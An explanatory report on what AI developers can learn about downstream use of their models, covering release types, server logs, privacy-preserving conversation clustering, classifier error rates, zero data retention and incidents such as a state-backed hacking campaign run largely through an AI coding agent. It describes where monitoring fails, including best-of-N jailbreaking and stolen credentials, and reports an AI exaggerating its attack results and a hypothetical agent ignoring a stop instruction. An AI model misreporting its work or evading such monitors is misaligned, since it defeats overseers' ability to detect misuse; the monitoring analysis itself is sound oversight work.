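# How much AI developers can know about downstream uses of their models

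## What is there to know about how a model is used?

After a developer releases an AI model, other people chat with it, build it into products, retrain it, or borrow the technique behind it. All of this counts as downstream use, and developers differ widely in how much of it they can see. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record every request, but one that lets anyone download its model may first learn of a particular use from a news report. "Developer" here means the organisation that trained the model or devised the method, which is often not the organisation named on the product.

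Several tools help developers learn something about downstream use. Server logs record requests. Know-your-customer checks establish who a customer is and sometimes what they intend. Watermarks are statistical or hidden signals in a model's output that a detector can recognise. Fingerprints are features of a model that identify it or the models people make from it. Incident reports are accounts of harm or near-harm sent to a developer, a database or an authority. How much these tools can reveal depends heavily on how the developer released the model.

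### One model, three kinds of release

DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached people by three routes. Anyone could use DeepSeek's chat app, which ran the model on DeepSeek's servers. A company with enough hardware could download the model and run it on its own machines. A rival laboratory could train its own model using the techniques described in DeepSeek's technical report. DeepSeek could read the questions people typed into its chat app, but not those a company asked its downloaded copy, and it might never learn that a rival had used its techniques.

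The company downloads a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted and that a program combines with a user's text to compute a reply. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) pointed out that such a file is both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that they can run on a suitable computer. A developer can therefore hand over the file, or keep it and let people use the tool. Shevlane compared the second option to giving someone a keycard for certain rooms of a building.

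Lending out the tool usually means offering an API (application programming interface), a channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model and gets replies back. A chat app does much the same thing with a screen in front. The three kinds of release follow from this:

1. A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not publish. Users reach it only through a service.
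2. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines.
3. A published method is a training technique, architecture or algorithm that its inventors describe in public, with or without code, but without a trained model.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out a finer division, with six levels of access from fully closed to fully open, and treated technical papers and training code separately, as components that help other people replicate a model. The coarser division is mostly enough here, because what a developer can know changes most when the weights leave its control and again when there are no weights to track. A model can also move from one category to another without the developer's consent. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later,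 but Solaiman recounted that they leaked after 12 days.

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behavior or suit it to a particular task. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than training a model from scratch. The result is called a derivative, as are models made by merging or compressing existing ones. Some developers offer fine-tuning through their API, in which case the altered model stays on their servers.

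Someone who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the base hardware for running DeepSeek-V3 at eight specialised processors, which cost about $256,000 before servers. Smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, could run on a personal computer. Prices will have changed since, but the difference in hardware affects what anyone can know about how a model is used. Most people who want to use a very large open-weight model will rent machines from a cloud company or pay someone else to run it, so some business, though probably not the developer, handles the requests. Running a small model on a laptop may leave no record with any company.

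### Five things a developer might know

"Knowing how a model is used" could mean any of at least five things:

1. who is using the model;
2. what they ask of it;
3. which product contains it;
4. what they do with the output;
5. what effect follows.

Suppose a small software firm sells a customer-service app to an energy supplier, and the app calls a closed model through an API. A clerk at the supplier pastes in a customer's complaint about a bill and asks for a polite letter refusing a refund. The complaint and the instruction go to the model developer's servers, and the letter comes back. If the developer keeps telemetry (records of requests, responses, accounts and timing), it has the whole text of the exchange.

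Yet the account belongs to the software firm. The clerk's name may not appear in the log, and the supplier's might appear only because the complaint happens to mention it. The developer may be able to guess what the product is, since apps often send the same standing instructions with every request, but it can't be sure, because a training company writing exercises for new clerks could send an almost identical request.

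The developer can't see what happens to the letter next. The clerk may send it, rewrite it, or decide that the customer was right and throw it away, and ordinary API traffic doesn't record which. Even if the developer knew that the clerk had sent it, they wouldn't know its effect. The customer may have given up a valid claim or may never have been owed any money, and someone would have to look at the bill to find out.

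A developer can also learn about effects from outside sources. If a newspaper reports that the supplier wrongly refused hundreds of refunds, the developer learns about an effect, and possibly about a product, without knowing which requests produced the letters. If the report does not name the model, the developer may not even know that the story concerns its model. Solaiman noted that people may struggle to trace the impact of a deployed system back to that system. Knowing one of the five items therefore does not require or guarantee knowing the others, and a developer with perfect logs can still lack the information it most needs.

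### Who holds the evidence

The people in the refund case form a chain: developer, host, application provider, user and affected person. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, describes the links after the developer. Hosts are cloud companies, or developers themselves, that make a model available to others. Application providers build products on it. Users may be individuals, companies or public bodies. Affected people, such as a job applicant whose CV a recruiter screened with AI, may never have used the model themselves.

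One company can fill several roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI, which is developer, host and app maker for ChatGPT. Duolingo used OpenAI's GPT-4 in its language-learning product Duolingo Max, which placed Duolingo between OpenAI and the learner. Microsoft hosted Mistral Large, a model from the French developer Mistral, on its Azure servers, so Microsoft stood between Mistral and the app makers. Companies between a developer and the people who use its model are intermediaries. They include cloud hosts, resellers, contractors and app makers, and each holds evidence that the developer may lack.

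A host can measure the total volume of requests, the volume by industry and region, and the minutes of downtime each month, all of which Stein and colleagues list. The app maker is better placed to know what a request was for, such as screening CVs or giving therapy, and whether its product lets the model use tools like a web browser. Both may handle the text of the request, although app makers and users often expect the host not to read it. It is mostly the user who knows what happened to the output. The person who feels its effect may have no idea that a model was involved.

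With open weights, hosting can mean offering a model for download or running it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed looking to businesses that offer downloads for the number of downloads, and to businesses that run the model for the number of queries or users. These numbers can differ greatly, since one downloaded copy might serve a million people or never be used.

Information about how a model is used does not automatically reach its developer. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya wrote that developers may lack data on deployment, while app makers generate such data but may be unable to share it because of privacy restrictions and worries about competitors. They contrasted OpenAI, which could learn a good deal about the use of GPT-4 through its own API and respond at once to a reported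 problem, with Meta, which had little access to such information after releasing Llama 3 for download through the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

How much a developer knows about use also depends on its commercial arrangement with the customer. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), also published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, compares several such arrangements. A developer that answers queries through a limited API keeps a high level of control over use. A developer knows less about what the buyer does if it sells a complete system with direct access to the model inside, or if it sells only code, which the buyer combines with its own data to train a model. Selling code is close to publishing a method, except that the seller knows who bought the code.

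Brown's practical concern was faults. The organisation that notices a fault is often not the one that can repair it, so reports have to be passed up the chain and warnings passed down. Doing this properly requires a list of everyone who uses the model, which Brown observed is hard to keep when people can download a model without telling its developer.

### Three kinds of information

Stein and Dunlop sorted what can be learned after a model's release into three kinds of information, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still relies on their classification. Model integration and usage information covers who uses a model and which applications contain it, broken down by industry and location. Application usage information covers how people use those applications. Impact and incident information covers specific harms and near-misses, as well as broader changes, such as those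 in employment.

Of the five items listed, the first kind of information covers the users and the products, the second covers the requests, and the third covers the effects. The remaining item, what people do with the output, is harder to place. Stein and colleagues put it under application usage and suggested that researchers could use watermarks to help them look for AI output online. But finding a passage on a website is different from reading the request that produced it, and different people are likely to do it. Neither a watermark detector nor a web search would find the refund letter, which went by post.

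Information on integration is scarce, even though it is largely a matter of customer lists and sounds the easiest to get. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes researchers piecing it together from surveys, voluntary self-reports, national accounts and public registers. Stein and Dunlop attribute the scarcity partly to hosts' reluctance to disclose the information, for reasons of competition and privacy.

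### Why developers look, and what they tell others

Developers want to know how their models are used so they can enforce their terms, catch serious misuse and find faults that testing missed. Shevlane noted that a developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it and block those who break the rules. Stein and Dunlop reported that some app providers were already scanning chats to find and close the accounts of state-backed hackers. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for responding to incidents, urged developers to monitor released models continuously, draw on user reports, news and incident databases, and set thresholds that would automatically alert staff.

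Developers may also want to measure how their models affect work and the economy, for their own planning or for public debate. Some also have duties. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for monitoring after release, as does guidance on generative AI from the American standards agency NIST.

People put private information into prompts, and a full account of who uses a model for what would be valuable to a competitor. A developer therefore has reasons not to examine all the usage data it could, or disclose everything it learns.

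How a model is released and where it is hosted limit what its developer could see. Within that limit, the developer's choices can further narrow what it sees. It may agree to zero data retention, which means it does not store a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. It may use a classifier, an automated system that labels requests as, say, likely misuse, and never examine the ordinary requests. Stein and Dunlop made a related distinction between information that companies already have and information that takes dedicated work to produce, such as a study of social effects. They wrote that most companies had only the first kind.

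Developers also choose what usage information to publish, and this is the choice outsiders can check most easily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average score was 25% for usage data and 29% for impact, and no company gave detailed figures for how much people used its flagship model. Google and xAI scored zero on usage data even though both offered their closed models through an API, so a lack of requests to count is very unlikely to explain their scores.

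A high score on the index also doesn't prove that a company knows how its models are used, because a company can earn a point by admitting that it lacks some piece of information and naming the party it depends on for it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored 80% and 100% respectively on usage data, yet both told Wan and colleagues that they lacked information from deployers about how intensively people used their models and for what purposes.

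By the spring of 2026, more information was public than ever on AI usage and possible effects on jobs, but the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remained unknown, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). The report also concluded that providers hosting their own services can track how and why people use models without compromising privacy. When usage figures from those companies are missing, it seems to be mostly by choice. Missing figures on harm are harder to interpret because users and affected people hold much of the evidence, so a developer that publishes none may not have reliable figures.

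## What do a developer's own servers record?

A developer that hosts its own closed model can record every request, but how much it learns depends on what each record contains, how long the developer keeps it, and whether anyone looks at it.

### One request, from arrival to deletion

When the clerk at the energy supplier asks for a polite letter refusing a refund, the software firm's app sends the request to the developer's API with a key, a long password that identifies the firm's account. The server can then log the account and the time. The prompt contains the clerk's text and the app's standing instructions. It often also contains the earlier turns of the conversation, which many apps resend each time because the model keeps no memory between requests.

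The model may need information, such as a customer's balance, before it can write the letter. Many apps provide tools, which are functions the app can run for the model. To use one, the model first returns a tool call, a short structured message that names the function and the customer number. The app looks up the balance on its own machines and sends the result back in a new request. The developer's server now has a record of the tool call and the result, but the developer can't see into the supplier's billing system.

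Classifiers may then score the exchange for signs of misuse. A refund letter will almost certainly score low and become one of a very large number of similar exchanges.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, according to its current documentation for API customers. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts and responses, along with data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Some API uses are exempt; for example, OpenAI lists no such retention for audio transcription. Approved business customers can also have their content left out of the logs.

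Some content also lasts longer because the customer is using a feature that has to store it, such as file uploads or saved conversations. OpenAI keeps much of this content until the customer deletes it. It also holds account details, billing information and usage statistics, which contain no prompts or responses. So if the refund letters turn out in October to have been wrong since March, OpenAI would probably still know how much the software firm used its models in March, but it would normally no longer have the letters.

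No one reads most of the exchanges on a developer's servers, because people review only those that automated systems flag. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps those its classifier flags so that they can be reviewed manually. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets a small number of designated staff read conversations that its systems have flagged for breaking its usage policy.

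### Reading a million conversations without a human reader

According to United Nations University, ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. No team could read them all, and many users would object if one tried. Anthropic uses a program called Clio, which has Claude read conversations and shows analysts only descriptions of groups of them. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the program in enough detail to follow a single conversation through it. Suppose a user called Maria asks Claude how to dispute a £200 cleaning charge from her landlord in Leeds.

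1. Clio starts with a random sample. Anthropic can draw conversations directly, which gives each the same chance of selection, or draw individual replies and keep one per conversation, which favours long conversations. It can also narrow the sample. Before the 2024 US elections it had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting.
2. Clio then extracts facets, meaning attributes of each conversation. A simple program can count the turns. For other facets Claude reads the conversation and answers a question, such as what the user's overall request was, in at most two sentences and without names or places. Maria's conversation becomes something like "the user asked for help disputing a charge from a landlord".
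3. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means sorts these into k groups, or clusters: it picks k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. There can be many thousands of clusters. Anthropic keeps the exact number secret, since it would help people work out how much coordinated abuse could pass unnoticed.
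4. Claude reads 50 summaries from inside a cluster and 50 of the closest ones outside it, then writes a title and a short description that sets the cluster apart from its neighbours.
5. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. If only Maria and two other people had written about cleaning charges, a cluster containing just the three of them would disappear.
6. Claude reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues defined this broadly enough to protect a 15-person business as well as an individual.

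Clio also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a broad heading and work down to disputes like Maria's. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

To test whether the resulting picture was accurate, they had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on known subjects. Clio put 94% of them into the right one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it sorted 84% correctly. Real traffic is probably harder to sort, because Claude had written the test conversations it was sorting and Clio received the 20 correct categories in advance. When Clio had to create its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics into one that also covered troubleshooting technology.

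Manual checks of real conversations are better evidence. Reviewers compared 200 of Claude's summaries with the original conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries covered long conversations on several topics and left out some of what the user had asked for. In a separate check, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

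The privacy steps also seem to work. An automated auditor, itself a language model, found identifying information in about 10% of raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries, but in none of the final cluster descriptions from a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic, which has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, later arranged an outside test. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to identify someone from a set of cluster descriptions, and identified nobody. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

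Larger minimums protect people like Maria but reduce detail. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that even the original version of Clio could not pick out a single user doing something terrible. They also warned that it cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent or determine what a user intended. Clio covers only the conversation, so it would not show whether Maria got her £200 back.

The descriptions can also make use look worse than it was. The instructions to Claude slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and if researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation without allowing "nothing" as an answer, it will find a problem. Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers gives the example of ordinary legal help being described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data will also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises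 against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is. It adds that the published accuracy figures apply to descriptions of topics, and that the original work did not validate Clio's judgements of how Claude behaved or how users felt.

Anthropic runs a different version of Clio to catch abuse. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that a small number of authorised staff can link this version's results to individual accounts. This version also leaves out the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy audit. In one case, it found a large set of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated because so many accounts were doing the same thing. They concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them.

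### What the usage studies leave out

Automated reading of this kind has allowed studies far larger than any survey. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the product's use from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of use. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and a fairly small share were about programming.

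OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that the sample was 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer plans, and that researchers did not read any messages. United Nations University lists further limitations: the sample excluded people under 18 and anyone who was not logged in, and the researchers inferred gender from users' names. The finding on programming, for example, describes people using a consumer app. A programmer who uses the same models through an employer's coding tool would not be in the sample.

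OpenAI now releases usage data regularly, and anyone can download and reuse the data from *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). According to OpenAI's notes on method, a sample running from July 2024 to December 2025 excludes users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and everything from deactivated or banned accounts. These exclusions are all reasonable for a study of ordinary use. But OpenAI bans accounts for misuse, so the sample leaves out many of the people it has caught, and it would be a mistake to use the data to estimate how common misuse is.

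For its first Economic Index, Anthropic took about a million conversations from one week and kept only those about work, as Deep Ganguli, who led its societal impacts team, explained in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). In 2026 it analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its agent for writing software, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

The companies chose the questions in these studies. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study its data using their own questions, which it believed was a first for public, independent research on an AI company's usage data. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is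 hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

The outside teams never saw any Claude conversations, which made mistakes hard to catch. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic also reviewed the results before passing them on. It changed or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, mostly descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards, and told the researchers why.

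The pilot included only conversations from individual plans, not those of Anthropic's Team, Enterprise or API customers. For Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. The clerk's refund letter would not have appeared in any of the three studies or in the consumer research on ChatGPT.

### Thousands of customers, one step at a time

Anthropic used API traffic in its February 2026 study of agents, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. The study defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The study drew on two sources because neither was enough on its own.

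Through its API, Anthropic could observe agents at thousands of customers, doing work that ranged from customer service to trading. But the company has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same piece of work, so it had to analyse each tool call separately, with the instructions and conversation history that came with it. It could not reconstruct how one action led to the next. For example, an agent at an online shop might change a customer's delivery address, reorder an expensive item, then delete the confirmation email. Each step is routine by itself, so an analyst could detect the fraud only by seeing the steps in sequence.

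Anthropic built Claude Code, so it can link requests into whole sessions and see how long Claude works, when it stops to ask a question and when the user interrupts. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Measuring this through the API would be very difficult. But Claude Code is only one product, used overwhelmingly for software, and patterns in its use may not hold for agents in a hospital or a bank.

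From a sample of 998,481 tool calls on the API, Anthropic estimated that 73% had a human involved in some way and that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. Anthropic treats the first figure as an upper limit, because Claude, which did the labelling, sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The estimate could also miss human involvement, because a customer's staff might check an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see. The sample counts actions rather than agents, so one coding job with hundreds of file edits affects the percentages far more than a restaurant booking.

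Some of the results could not be interpreted without more context. The riskiest clusters included agents that appeared to be stealing data, but Anthropic believed that many of these were security tests. It also could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. Even with the full text of a tool call, a developer may be unable to tell a real crime from a test.

### A hundred conversations in a hundred million

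That would matter less if serious misuse were common, because even a rough filter would then find many real cases. Suppose, though, that only 100 of a service's 100 million conversations are seriously malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious ones and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one innocent conversation in a thousand.

The classifier flags 90 of the 100 malicious conversations and about 100,000 (0.1%) of the remaining 99,999,900, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need more than 8,000 hours to check them all, and would spend nearly all of that time reading the private conversations of people who did nothing wrong.

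A developer can add another check that makes its mistakes independently of the classifier. If this check keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 81 malicious and about 1,000 innocent conversations remain flagged. One flag in 13 is then correct, and reading all the flagged conversations takes about 90 hours. The classifier misses ten malicious conversations and the extra check removes another nine, so 19 are missed in total.

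This result depends almost entirely on the second classifier making its errors independently of the first. Tamkin and colleagues found patterns in the wrong flags at Anthropic. Classifiers flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and Anthropic bans tracking people. They also flagged harmless programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A second classifier trained on similar examples could easily make the same mistakes. If it kept half of the false flags instead of 1%, about 50,000 would remain and the extra check would have achieved very little.

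A catch rate of 90% may also be too high. Anthropic's classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These figures are only rough measures of how often the classifiers failed, because some conversations in each cluster may have been acceptable, and Tamkin and colleagues used Claude's own ratings of concern to decide where the classifiers were going wrong. Still, the figures suggest that the classifiers' performance varies a great deal by subject.

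The most useful extra check is often a different kind of evidence, such as what else an account has done, as far back as the logs go, or whether other accounts are behaving the same way. People who seriously misuse a model rarely stop at one conversation, so a developer has more evidence to work with than the example allows.

### An espionage campaign and a school shooting

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a case in which it had plenty of this kind of evidence. It had detected suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a group that it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations around the world, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with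 the authorities.

Claude carried out most of the operation, 80% to 90% by Anthropic's estimate, so much of the campaign passed through Anthropic's servers. It probably also helped that the attackers used Anthropic's own product, where the company can follow whole sessions. But Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so a success reported in the logs did not prove that anyone had broken in. The public has to take the attribution to China largely on trust because the logs behind it are private.

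Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems, which scan for misuse including the possible furthering of violence, also flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account months before the shooting. On February 10, 2026, the attacker, who was 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five children and a teacher at a secondary school.

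In a letter to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon, OpenAI said that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI said it banned the account in June 2025 but, based on what it could see at the time, did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

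According to this description, the recording, the flag and the human review all worked, and the hard part was judging what the user meant to do. Banning the account then cut off further evidence from it, although a banned user may open another account or move to a different company's model.

It is disputed whether the messages were so hard to judge. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company knew of the planned attack and consciously decided not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia has also sued, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI would not give the provincial government the chats (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Without the chats, outsiders cannot tell whether the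 reviewers misread clear evidence or never had any.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, DW reported. By late February OpenAI had concluded that its revised rules would have led to a referral, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The revision changed how certain OpenAI must be before it calls the police, but the messages would have been the same under either set of rules. Because attacks are rare, a lower threshold might catch the next attacker but will also send officers to the homes of people who were writing fiction or venting and would never have hurt anyone.

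### What developers publish

British Columbia is suing to learn more, but most outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose. Usage and impact were among the most opaque topics in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues found that the average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025.

Some of that fall may come from changes in the test. Wan and colleagues substantially revised the scoring criteria and added new ones on usage data and monitoring. They also assessed several companies for the first time, and had to gather the information themselves for six of the companies they scored, including Anthropic. But some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before.

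Developers of open-weight models see much less of what their users do than developers of closed models, but they scored higher overall. IBM and AI21 Labs account for much of that lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged only 30.

The index came out too early to cover the 2026 releases. OpenAI's Signals now includes separate figures on business adoption, which its 2025 study of ChatGPT left out, and Anthropic has published the cluster descriptions that its three outside teams received. It is doubtful that other companies will follow. Wan and colleagues did not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics. They noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle, and suspected that these companies want to avoid a very low score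 but have little to gain from a high one.

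## What is lost when business customers opt out of logging?

Suppose the software firm behind the customer-service app obtains zero data retention (ZDR) from the model's developer. The clerk's request for a refund letter still reaches the developer's servers in full, because the model needs the text to write a reply. But after the servers return the letter, the developer keeps neither it nor the request.

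OpenAI normally deletes the text in its abuse-monitoring logs within 30 days, so for most API traffic it loses about a month of records under zero data retention (ZDR). That month matters mostly for investigations. A developer can use stored text to reread a suspicious exchange, run an improved classifier over old traffic, or notice that two accounts are working on the same thing. Under ZDR, it can only check a request while its servers are handling it, and it can't later sample conversations to study how people use its models.

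### What the developer still has

ZDR is for business customers, and the developer has to approve each arrangement. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that ZDR has never applied to OpenAI's consumer plans, free or paid.

The developer still has account details, billing records and usage statistics. It would know that the software firm sent 40,000 requests on Tuesday and what they cost. If the firm's traffic suddenly tripled at three in the morning, the developer could notice without having any of the text.

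Classifiers also still work under ZDR, since they can score a request while the model is answering it. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for ZDR customers so that it can enforce its usage policy. It may also store the prompts and responses themselves where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse, so ZDR customers rely partly on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as misuse.

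According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps images for manual review, even under ZDR, if its classifier flags them as possible child sexual abuse material. It does this because American law requires it to report apparent cases.

ZDR also doesn't cover features that have to store content. OpenAI lists file uploads, fine-tuning jobs and batches of queued requests as ineligible, and may keep their contents even when a customer has ZDR on. When a model uses a tool to send text to another company's service, that company's rules apply to the text.

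### OpenAI's other retention settings

OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring, like its Zero Data Retention (ZDR) arrangement, keeps a customer's text out of the abuse logs, but it lets the customer keep using features that store data. One such feature saves a model's responses for at least 30 days so that an app can retrieve them later. Under ZDR, OpenAI treats that feature as off even if the customer's software requests it. Customers with either arrangement are responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

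Private Retention and Safety Retention bring back some storage. OpenAI can tell a customer in writing that a particular model no longer qualifies for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI then keeps the customer's text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Automated systems can check those logs, but staff may not read them unless the law requires it.

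Safety Retention goes further, and OpenAI uses it only when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep any content its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that content. The existing protection still applies to the customer's other traffic.

### Six weak signals

Under ordinary ZDR, a classifier screens each request as it arrives. The request may include earlier turns of the same conversation, but the classifier cannot connect it with a different conversation from last week or one on another account.

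Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question would be normal from a student or a system administrator, but the two together might be preparation for an attack.

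Combining a user's requests can make an attacker much easier to identify. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that a certain question is ten times as common among attackers as among everyone else. A user who asks it has roughly a one in 100,000 chance of being an attacker, which is too low for any sensible developer to act on. If the same user asks six such questions, each independent of the others, the odds grow tenfold with each question and are about even after the sixth. A system that discards each request before the next one arrives can't combine this evidence, so its estimate never rises above one in 100,000.

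Real questions are not independent, so this exaggerates the benefit. A security tester the company has hired to look for holes might also ask all six, and after the first two, the other four would add little information. Looking across sessions gives a developer a much shorter list of people to investigate, but someone still has to work out which of them are attackers.

Other kinds of misuse depend even more on repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. A classifier that examines only the successful version has, by definition, failed to flag it. The hundreds of near-identical failed attempts are much easier to detect, but only if someone has kept a record of them.

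An attacker may also be using someone else's account. A thief who steals a bank's API key also gets the bank's zero data retention (ZDR) and benefits from its reputation. Anthropic has seen misuse involving stolen business credentials, and wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that such cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Usage statistics help a little, but a careful thief can keep the volume normal.

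Sometimes no human attacker is involved, as in OpenAI's example of an AI agent that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. Each of its actions could be unremarkable, and the instruction to stop might come much earlier in the task.

### The 30-day rule

In April 2026 Anthropic finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It changed its retention policy on June 9, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required anyone using either, on any platform, to accept 30 days' retention of prompts and responses. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

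The rule made no difference to consumers, since Anthropic already kept their chats. Businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on wherever they wanted to use the new models, but they could keep ZDR for older ones.

As with Anthropic's other traffic, only a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged text, and each access was recorded in a log they could not alter. Anthropic automatically deleted text after 30 days unless it had been flagged or the law required keeping it. Flagged text could be kept for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis published by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

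Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning and did not want its private questions on Anthropic's servers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules, including the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That is too sweeping, because the GDPR lets companies store personal data for limited periods if they have a legal basis. But client contracts and professional secrecy can be stricter, and a bank may have to notify every customer when it lets a new company hold its data.

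In a risk report in August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not do the same, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests while keeping ZDR. It said it had heard customers "loud and clear". Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic planned to soften its rule. At the start of September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), under which the customer holds the stored text. Anthropic had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks, so the work had probably begun well before OpenAI's post.

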